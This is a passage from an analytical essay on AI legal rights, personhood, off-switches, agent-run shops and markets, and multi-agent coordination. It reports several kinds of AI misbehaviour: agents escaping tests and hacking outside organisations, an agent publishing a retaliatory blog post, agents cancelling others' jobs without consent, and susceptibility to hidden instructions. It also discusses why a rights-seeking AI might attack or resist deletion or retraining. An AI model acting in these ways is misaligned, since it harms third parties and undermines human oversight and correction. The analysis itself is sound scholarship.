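Each round of trade earns each side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but an attack happens only once. After 1,667 rounds each side has earned 5,001, and the total keeps growing. One large contract not to attack couldn't achieve the same result, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

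Salib and Goldstein leave out the chance that trade will end, and suggest that discounting future gains would generally just mean more rounds. That is too optimistic. If trade has a fixed chance c of ending after each round, the expected total is:

3 ÷ c

The expected total exceeds 5,000 only if c is below 0.06 per cent. At 0.1 per cent it is 3,000, however patient the two sides are. An AI that expected the next government to repeal its rights might therefore do better by attacking at once. The model also fixes the payoff from attacking at 5,000, though years of profitable trade would leave more to seize.

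People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't operate. An AI that was better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason. But an AI with enough computing power can copy itself, which the surgeon can't do. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose stop protecting people once human labour has no value to AI.

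Even if every assumption holds, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting. Rights give both sides a better option, but each must believe that the other will take it. The historical evidence is mildly encouraging. In one review that Salib and Goldstein cite, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. However, Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite trading heavily with each other.

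### Rights, duties and the bundle

Property also makes duties possible. In the earlier dispute over coffee beans, the roaster couldn't recover anything from the café's agent because the software had no money. An agent with its own funds could pay damages, and it would have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on not using its wealth to gain the ability to overpower people. They would base the penalty for a violation on how much power the AI stood to gain, since the violation may not have caused any damage yet.

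They would withhold several rights that people have.

| Right | Salib and Goldstein's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, property, lawsuits | Grant | They make trade worthwhile for both sides. |
| Voting and free speech | No firm view | Foreign companies trade securely without a vote. |
| Copying itself without oversight | Refuse | Copies could soon outnumber people. |
| Improving itself | Refuse | A sudden gain in power could upset the balance. |
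| Broad privacy | Refuse | People need to know what the AI can do. |

Separating rights like this treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, develop that idea furthest in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They argue that communities confer personhood to solve practical problems and needn't discover who "really" has it. Maritime law, for instance, lets a claimant sue a ship because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If nobody appears to defend the ship, a court can sell it to pay the claim. New Zealand, by contrast, made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 because local Māori regard it as an ancestor, and the law recognises their duty to care for it.

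An AI might need only the legal rights and duties that a ship has. Leibo and colleagues imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software, much as it can arrest a ship. They call one such arrangement "sanctionability without suffrage", meaning that courts could punish the AI but it couldn't vote. A program would be harder to arrest than a ship, though, because it may have copies on servers in several countries. A court would first need a reliable way to identify it.

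### The moral argument

Whether people owe anything to an AI itself is a separate question. A calculating system that felt nothing could still qualify for the rights Salib and Goldstein propose if it were capable enough. People might have a duty not to inflict suffering on a system that could suffer, even if it were too weak to pose a threat.

Supporters of the moral argument often start from the view that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of. If so, a computer running the right processes could have experiences, and things could go well or badly for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes emotions the test, arguing in *Who Has Rights?* that an AI without them has no moral rights and shouldn't have legal ones.

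Nobody can yet apply such a test with confidence. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, expects AI systems that may be moral persons or may fall far short. People could sacrifice real human interests for a system that has no interests of its own, or gravely wrong a moral person by treating it as a tool. The stakes may also be larger than for any human. The blog post *how robots and monsters might break* (2015) points out that if robots could feel superhuman pleasure, some moral theories might require people to impoverish themselves for the robots' benefit.

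Salib and Goldstein advise people who care about AI welfare to use the safety argument instead, since behaviour is easier to observe than feeling. They add that people rarely grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice, and give factory farming as an example. The advice is politically shrewd, but the safety argument would do little for a system too weak to bargain, just as a right to sign contracts would do little for a battery hen. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, frame the problem better by treating unsafe AI and mistreated AI as two separate dangers that developers must avoid.

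### The "rights monster"

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes the fullest recent case against AI personhood. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. They distinguish the two kinds of legal person: natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, and juristic persons, such as companies, which have rights because it is convenient.

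Some argue that an AI could deserve natural personhood only if it had a unified consciousness that lasted over time and included strongly good and bad experiences. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture. Even if a leading model did have experiences, they argue, these wouldn't belong to one lasting subject, because such a model increasingly operates as a swarm. A company may run thousands of copies at once and then close them all, so it is hard to say which copy would hold the right.

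This is a strong objection to giving today's models human rights. It is weaker against the moral argument as a whole, because a being can matter morally without being a person. If a process in a data centre could suffer, its suffering wouldn't be acceptable just because the process was brief.

Copying raises a further problem. Hoel (2026) warns in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that AI systems with a vote would soon outvote all human beings. The philosophical post *New in Draft* shows why no simple rule avoids this. It describes an imaginary scientist, Shriya, who duplicates herself so that the copy can stay at home with her newborn. The copy seems to deserve the same rights, and probably half of Shriya's money. But if every copy gets a vote, anyone who can make copies can create voters, whereas a thousand copies that share one bank account are together no richer than the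 original. Copying therefore rules out votes for AI much more clearly than it rules out property.

Hoel and Aguirre reply that giving AI systems some of these rights and duties will lead to giving them the rest. People readily see human qualities in AI, and AI systems, unlike rivers or ships, can argue for their own rights. Companies have gained many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and an AI in charge of a company could use them all. Hoel and Aguirre therefore oppose Delaware's exploration of AI-run companies. The history of companies only partly supports their argument. After two centuries, American companies can influence state and national elections but still can't vote in them.

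Some critics worry more that companies would benefit. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that machines aren't the kind of thing that can have rights, and that talk of robot rights is a smoke screen that could shield companies from accountability. Companies already try related arguments. After a 14-year-old boy killed himself following months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, the company told a Florida court that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. It also argued that product liability law didn't apply because it offered a service. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument (Schneier, 2026, *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*). The company was relying on its users' rights, not the chatbot's, but if chatbots had rights of their own, such companies would have another argument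 to try.

### Switching off a system that has rights

Yoshua Bengio and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, worry that rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous AI. Alexander and Simon (2026) respond in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, drawing on American law. They assume the hardest case, in which a future AI is a natural person with a right to go on existing. They don't think current language models qualify, and they don't recommend building systems that would.

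Alexander and Simon's answer depends on the difference between suspension and deletion. An off-switch, as they use the term, stops the system but saves its state and its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. A kill-switch destroys the system permanently. Courts routinely weigh conflicting rights, and here a court would weigh the AI's right to exist against people's right to protection from catastrophic harm. Alexander and Simon conclude that suspension would be lawful in almost every case that matters for safety, as long as someone reviewed it regularly. They suggest that a trusted system such as Bengio's Scientist AI could do the reviewing.

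Deletion is harder to justify than suspension because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. A court that balances rights will usually also ask whether a milder measure, such as suspension, would work. The government would then have to show that even a stored copy was too dangerous to keep, perhaps because someone could steal and restart it.

A hearing need not delay the response to an emergency. American officials can already seize spoiled food and let its owner object later, and the same approach would suit an AI attacking a power grid. Alexander and Simon add that a system with rights may resist less than one without them. They compare the choice to one between detaining a cooperative suspect and defusing a minefield in a hailstorm.

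Storage may also partly fix the weakness that Salib and Goldstein found in promises not to delete. They assumed that whatever the AI gained, humans lost. But storing a model costs a company very little, while the prospect of running again might be worth a great deal to the AI. People are more likely to keep a promise that costs them little. But the promise would reassure the AI only if reviews sometimes ended in release, since indefinite suspension is much the same as deletion.

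The argument is less helpful on retraining, which developers use far more often than deletion. Retraining can leave a system running with different goals, and an AI that cared about its original goals might regard that as no better than deletion. An off-switch also stops only the copies people can find.

### The state bans

Several American states have already decided the question. Idaho's 2022 law (*Idaho Legislation*) provides that "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". It also covers "environmental elements", so a river like the Whanganui couldn't be a legal person there. The law protects the status of companies, towns and other bodies that Idaho recognised before July 2022.

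North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and that Tennessee's legislature had approved one by late April. The Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also worried about people trying to marry their AI companions.

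The bans differ in scope. A Kentucky proposal would also stop defendants from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). That provision resembles California's AB 316 and is useful whatever AI turns out to be. Pluribus News' *States want to clarify* reports that an Ohio bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient". Although a legislature can decide who may sue, its vote has no effect on whether a system is conscious.

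The Regulatory Review objects that these laws close the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues. "Permanently" is too strong, because a later legislature can repeal them. The bans can work without a review date, but adding one would have almost no downside.

### When to decide

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. They argue that weak systems would stay under human control even with rights, and that an early grant would show more capable successors that people intended to trade. The signal would be convincing because people would be paying for work they could have taken for free. On this view, AI systems should get rights once they can use them to their own advantage. The law treats children similarly, letting them cancel most contracts they sign.

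Property rights for AI systems would be harder to reverse than a ban on AI personhood. Hardly anyone would lose if Idaho repealed its ban, whereas withdrawing property rights from AI systems would hurt everyone who had come to rely on them. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would unite to override the rights after an AI had done something terrifying. They probably would after an open attack, but if the harm had been gradual over many years, the AI's creditors and staff might well defend it.

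An early ban is therefore the safer legal mistake, but it has drawbacks. It gives a capable AI good reason to expect deletion, which makes conflict more likely in Salib and Goldstein's game. A ban also makes it harder for courts to protect any systems that turn out to have interests. The ban does less harm to victims of ownerless programs, because courts can often seize property without treating it as a person.

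The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 doesn't propose legal rights for AI. Anthropic aims to leave long-term questions about relations between people and AI to wider society, and for now it asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight. The Regulatory Review quotes Anthropic as calling Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain". This position is reasonable for a company, which has no authority to settle such questions for everyone else. It also suits Anthropic, which owns its models for as long as the questions stay open.

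While the question of whether AI systems should have rights remains open, they are still property, and an owner may delete one before anyone reaches an answer. Governments could prevent that without granting any rights by requiring developers to keep secure copies of their most advanced systems when they retire them. The storage would be wasted if those systems turn out to have no interests, but if they do have some, people could still take them into account.

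## Can the frictions be foreseen?

Supporters and critics of early rules disagree about how much anyone can foresee. In trials since 2025, companies and researchers have had agents run shops, buy from one another and share work. Other researchers had already published lists of the problems they expected, so their predictions can be checked against the results.

### Shops run by agents

In 2025 Anthropic let an AI agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, ran on the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler.

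Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. Anthropic reports that it also claimed for a while to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

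A second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes newer models, better software for tracking customers and costs, and two more agents: a chief executive, Seymour Cash, and a designer of branded goods. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most useful changes was a routine requirement that Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

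The agents also made new mistakes. Both Claudius and Cash were ready to agree in advance on the price of a large January onion purchase, until an employee told them a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal, which had its own machine, manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

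Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the trial and had no second shop for comparison, so it is hard to tell which change contributed most to the improvement. Its employees had also begun to tire of haggling, which probably explains part of it.

Andon Labs later opened a public shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026, with an agent called Luna in charge. Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop stocked tote bags, games and several books about AI, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

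Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and they were right. Early on, the shop had spent roughly $15,000 on stock and sold about $2,000 of it, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*. When a local reporter visited in September, there were no customers and the shop was still losing money. An AI-run café in Stockholm isn't profitable either. It makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in, as Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

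Luna had less trouble with its staff than with its accounts. It advertised for workers, interviewed them by phone and hired two full-time. It told applicants that it was an AI if they asked, but didn't always volunteer this. The two workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, according to Fortune (2026). In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had forgotten the policy it wrote itself and needed a reminder, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna had issued repeated warnings, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. In September Schäfer still described the employees as satisfied in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*.

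We can't learn much about working under AI managers in general from two workers with guaranteed pay. The losses are also hard to interpret, because many boutiques with human managers lose money in their first year. The shop may not depend on sales, either. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except to market Andon Labs.

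### Markets made of agents

A shop tests one agent among many people. Researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University built a simulated market in which agents act for both sides. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, invented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and amenities, and paid for an offer. The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

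customer's gain = (value × fit) − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every one of the customer's requirements and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price. Suppose a customer wants an outdoor table and tacos that cost $10 on average. She gains $11 if her agent pays $9 at a restaurant that offers both, and loses $9 if the restaurant turns out to have no outdoor tables.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the highest possible total. The agents did worse with an ordinary search tool, though the leading models still did better than choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

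The agents rarely compared offers. Depending on the model and the type of business, they took the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, which slightly overstates the mildest case, where agents chose first offers 60 per cent of the time and third offers 13 per cent. Even that gap would give a restaurant more reason to speed up its replies than to improve its food.

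When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Some businesses also tried fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions to the buying agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, while weaker models sometimes sent every payment to the business using them.

Newer models may well compare offers more carefully than these did. Past transactions also didn't affect later ones in this market. A real customer whose agent kept booking bad restaurants could switch to another agent, and a restaurant that lied would collect bad reviews.

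Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, asked whether agents would start to trade without being given a market. They put six identical agents in a simulated world for up to 25 days and repeated this 24 times. Each agent began with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus a small amount whenever it used its model, so an idle agent would run out within 13 days. Each day there were three computer security puzzles to solve, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could send messages, vote and give each other energy, but had no instructions about how to treat one another.

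Trade did appear in the 12 worlds of the main comparison. Agents made 86 transfers of energy, some of them loans, and 32 of the transfers rescued an agent that lacked the energy for the next day's charge. In half of these worlds the agents elected a leader who assigned the puzzles, while in the other half the leader had no power and software assigned them at random. Giving the leader the power to assign puzzles increased inequality among the agents by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, but reduced the number of days on which nobody received work. A few candidates promised puzzles in return for votes. One of them won, gave the work to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

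Zhang and Shang also ran a world without paid work, where the agents talked and voted but transferred nothing. They conclude that trade needed production. The evidence is thin because they ran only one such world, and its agents had little reason to trade. The agents had a public supply of energy and still had some left when they used up their allotted model calls.

The vote-buying is more informative because the agents reproduced one of the oldest problems with elections without being told to. Economists' knowledge of institutions comes from studying people, but at least some of it should carry over to these agents, since language models learn from human writing.

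### Groups of agents

Soon many people's agents will try to get the same thing at once, such as an appointment or a share of a budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared having a single agent serve everyone with giving each person an agent that could message the others. The researchers wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and usually ran each one 20 times. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

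| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share a queue for releasing software | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients seek places at a full clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Share of patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

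In the fourth setting, friends shared a food order or a booking, and one of them made a particular request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As groups grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. By contrast, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, which Claude Opus 5 never did. With the shared orders, agents often paid before reading their messages. In at least 94 per cent of completed orders, someone had sent the paying agent the request, but the agent had it in view in only 47 to 67 per cent.

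The effects of the remedies varied just as much. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the results in every group that shared a computing budget. Letting only one agent pay did almost nothing for the shared orders, but software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages did help. It corrected 73 per cent of the orders that Claude Opus 5 had previously got wrong, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran them without it. At the clinic, firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day raised the separate agents' success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84 per cent. Claude Opus 5 agents at the clinic also did better when they couldn't message each other and relied only on shared patient notes.

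Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios so that requests would compete. They used an AI judge to decide whether agents had consented, and did not check its decisions against human judgment. The comparison also favours the single agent because it sees everyone's request. Outside the laboratory, friends ordering dinner might accept sharing their requests with one agent, but two rival companies probably wouldn't.

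Agents can also fail as a group when they all have the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a manager agent and eight programmer agents write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and money. The researchers used the choice a single agent made on the same task as the standard.

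Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. But in recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Nobody could have predicted one result from the other, or either from the model's general ability.

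Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. The teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did, noticed fewer harms, and fixed fewer of those they noticed. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the sepsis gap but much less of the gap in the news task.

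Two remedies helped: a safety lead, which was a programmer agent with authority to fix anything in the system, and a document in which the manager set out what the whole system had to do to be safe. Together, they brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's standard, and the same combination worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals. Group chats and mutual review were unreliable. The study used only Claude models and tasks where earlier work had already found a gap, so it is weak evidence of how often teams fail, though good evidence of how they fail.

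### Predictions and outcomes

Two works published before these trials provide a fair test of whether the frictions can be foreseen. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) has a chapter on what happens when many people's assistants deal with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways groups of agents can go wrong. The table compares five of their predictions with the results.

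| Friction | Who named it | What happened in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Collective action problems: each agent serves its own user, and everyone ends up worse off. | Gabriel and colleagues | Appeared in all four settings where people had separate agents. |
| Accountability diffusion: nobody clearly answers for what a group of agents does. | Hammond and colleagues | Appeared in a related form, when team members left safety problems to each other. |
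| Correlated failures: similar agents make the same mistake. | Hammond and colleagues | Appeared on a small scale. Claudius and its chief executive ran on the same model and both accepted the onion contract. |
| Commitment races: the assistant that commits fastest and hardest gets its way. | Gabriel and colleagues | Appeared in part. Speed won sales, but without any threats. |
| Collusion: agents cooperate where they ought to compete. | Hammond and colleagues | Did not appear. |

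Three of the five predicted frictions appeared, at least in a related form, and a fourth appeared in part. That is a better record than critics of early rules would expect. But the predictions were broad, which made them easier to get right, and the causes often differed from those the researchers had in mind.

Gabriel and colleagues expected collective action problems because an assistant can gain something for its user by refusing to cooperate. The GPT and Qwen agents that cut back other people's jobs fit that description. Most of the other failures involved agents that did nothing or paid before reading a message, which gained their users nothing. The chapter illustrates commitment with Rita, who loves Japanese food, and Robert, who prefers Italian. Rita's assistant might act a split second sooner than Robert's, book a sushi restaurant and insist that Robert's agree. In the simulated market,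 speed helped simply because buying agents didn't wait for a second offer.

We can conclude very little from the absence of collusion in the simulated market, because its sellers had no chance to learn from one sale to the next, unlike the pricing programs that learned to keep prices high. A few hundred agents making one-off purchases could not have produced anything like the flash crash, which Gabriel and colleagues also discuss.

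Some frictions appear on neither list. Buying agents choose worse when they have more options. Claudius, the shopkeeper, was too obliging to make a profit and gave in to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful had led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Luna needed a reminder to enforce its own policy, and most members of the larger teams never acted. The earlier researchers worried mainly about assistants that would push their users' interests too hard, and a rule written in 2024 to restrain such agents would not have prevented any of these problems.

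### The chance of a wrong rule

The trials suggest splitting p, the chance that an early rule is wrong, into two parts, since a rule can fail either because the friction never arrives or because the remedy doesn't work. If f is the chance that the friction is real, and r is the chance that the remedy works when it is:

p = 1 − (f × r)

On this evidence, f is fairly high for broad frictions such as collective action problems, but r is much lower. Srinivasan and colleagues tried 12 ways of organising the sepsis team, and only one reliably matched the single agent. A legislature that had required a second agent to review every agent's work would have chosen a sensible remedy that mostly failed. Appointing a lead agent solved the problem in the computing budget task but did not help in the dinner task.

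Suppose f is 0.8 and r is 0.5, so p is 0.6. With the invented costs used earlier, settling the rules now costs 24 on average (0.6 × 40), while waiting costs 35 if the practice is hard to undo and 15 if it is easy. Now suppose a trial costs 4 and raises r to 0.8 by showing which remedy works. That lowers p to 0.36 and the average total to 18.4 (4 + 0.36 × 40). The trial is then the best choice if the practice is hard to undo, and waiting is still best if it is easy.

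The value of r also depends on the kind of rule. A law that makes a principal pay when its agent cancels a stranger's job works equally well whether the agent was ruthless or careless, so legislators could pass it without knowing which fault to expect. A law that requires a particular safeguard, such as a lead agent or a second reviewer, is much more likely to be wrong. Regulators would need to test the safeguard in the setting where it will apply, and again with each new model, because the same model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

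## Can institutions cope, and can they tell who is acting?

A shopkeeping agent that forgets its own policies mostly costs its owner money. But an agent that does its job well can cause trouble for everyone else, because courts, journals and public offices rely on most people not bothering to contact them. People usually write a grant application or a formal complaint only if they care about the result, because it takes them hours or days, but an agent can write one in minutes.

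### How effort limits demand

A person will usually apply for something if the expected gain exceeds the cost of applying:

P × V > C

P is the chance of success, V is what success is worth, and C is the cost in time and effort. Suppose a small arts fund gives grants of $5,000 and a weak applicant has a 1 per cent chance of getting one, so her expected gain is $50. If the form takes her ten hours and she values each hour at $20, she won't apply. If an agent can fill it in for $2, she will. At that price, any chance above 1 in 2,500 would make applying worthwhile, so applications could keep rising even when most of them had almost no chance of success.

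Now suppose the fund has enough staff to read 100 applications a week. It used to receive 90, of which 30 deserved a grant. Agents double the number to 180, but only five of the extra 90 deserve one. The fund has three ways to respond:

- It can read everything in order. The queue then grows by 80 a week, and after ten weeks a new applicant waits eight weeks before anyone opens her form.
- It can read everything faster, spending a little over half the usual time on each application.
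- It can pick 100 at random. It then reads about 19 deserving applications a week, down from 30, although more deserving people have applied.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a flood of weak applications hurts strong applicants even if reviewers never approve a weak one.

Effort was never a very fair filter, though, because it also deters people who are ill, overworked or bad at forms. The five extra deserving applicants may well be people like that. A longer form would drive them away again and barely slow an agent down.

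### Where the flood has arrived

The best-documented case is arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers before peer review. Its monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit to how many papers one person could produce, so arXiv's volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few who went far beyond it. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

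On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. It called the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors were taking up far more than their share of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). Good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

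That doesn't prove the cap failed. October is often busier than September, and in 2024 submissions rose by more than a sixth between the two months, compared with 4 per cent in 2026. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month is too short to tell. The cap also has a gap, which the blogger telescoper (2026) noticed the next day. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so five co-authors who take turns can post ten papers a month.

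Avasthi (2026) objects more fundamentally that the cap fits the amount of published science to the hours that volunteers can spare. A researcher whose agents run analyses overnight may honestly produce more than two good papers a month, and even rejected papers count towards her limit. This is a strong argument against a permanent cap but a weaker one against a temporary one. SocArXiv, a similar archive for social science, used a temporary measure well. It turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. SocArXiv's director, Cohen (2026), describes how this eased the pressure on moderators while a committee wrote a lasting policy.

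Volunteers also maintain much of the world's open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The data-transfer program curl used to pay people who found security flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026 to discourage a stream of worthless AI-written reports. In the same month, the drawing tool tldraw began closing all code contributions from outsiders. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, built a system that lets a project accept work only from people someone has vouched for.

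The number of replies to a public consultation can matter as much as their quality. In June 2025 Southern California's air quality agency narrowly rejected rules to cut pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 e-mails opposing them. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the e-mail campaign had used an AI-powered service. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency. The board might have voted the same way without the e-mails, but it did not know how many residents had really sent them.

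Most of these cases involve people using AI tools, and some of those tools had little autonomy. Self-directed agents would make the problem worse, because nobody would have to decide to send each paper or e-mail. They would also weaken the most natural remedy, a per-person limit such as two papers or one comment. An institution can enforce that limit only if it can count people, and an agent can open a hundred accounts.

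### The intrusions of 2026

Identity matters even more when an agent does damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had left a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). OpenAI has since warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems too.

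Anthropic then searched its records of more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had entered another organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). They learned who had been in their systems only because Anthropic checked its records and told them. A careless or dishonest company might not have checked or told them.

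The companies answered first to the public, largely on their own terms. In August a group of House Democrats asked both chief executives to testify but had no power to compel them, according to WDOV's *House Democrats Urge AI CEOs To Testify On Hacks* (2026). Both companies replied in writing with some information. Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led the request, said neither had been open enough, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

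In September a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, citing AB 316 to stop the company from blaming its agents (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued. His complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, after disclosing only 27 cases to the public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

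The state wants fines of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, but an order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more than any fine.

Some observers doubted that the incident was as dramatic as it was made to sound. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun remarks that stories about dangerous models also promote the models to investors as powerful. Others noted that OpenAI's staff had switched off some safeguards for the test, so the result shouldn't have been a great surprise. If they are right, there is a stronger case for holding the company responsible, because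 people made the decisions that let the agents out.

### People who meet an agent

Agents can also cause trouble for people who never chose to deal with them. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project wanted a human to take responsibility for each contribution, and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent looked through Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of guarding his territory. He describes the dispute in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The news site Ars Technica then retracted an article about it because the article contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh.

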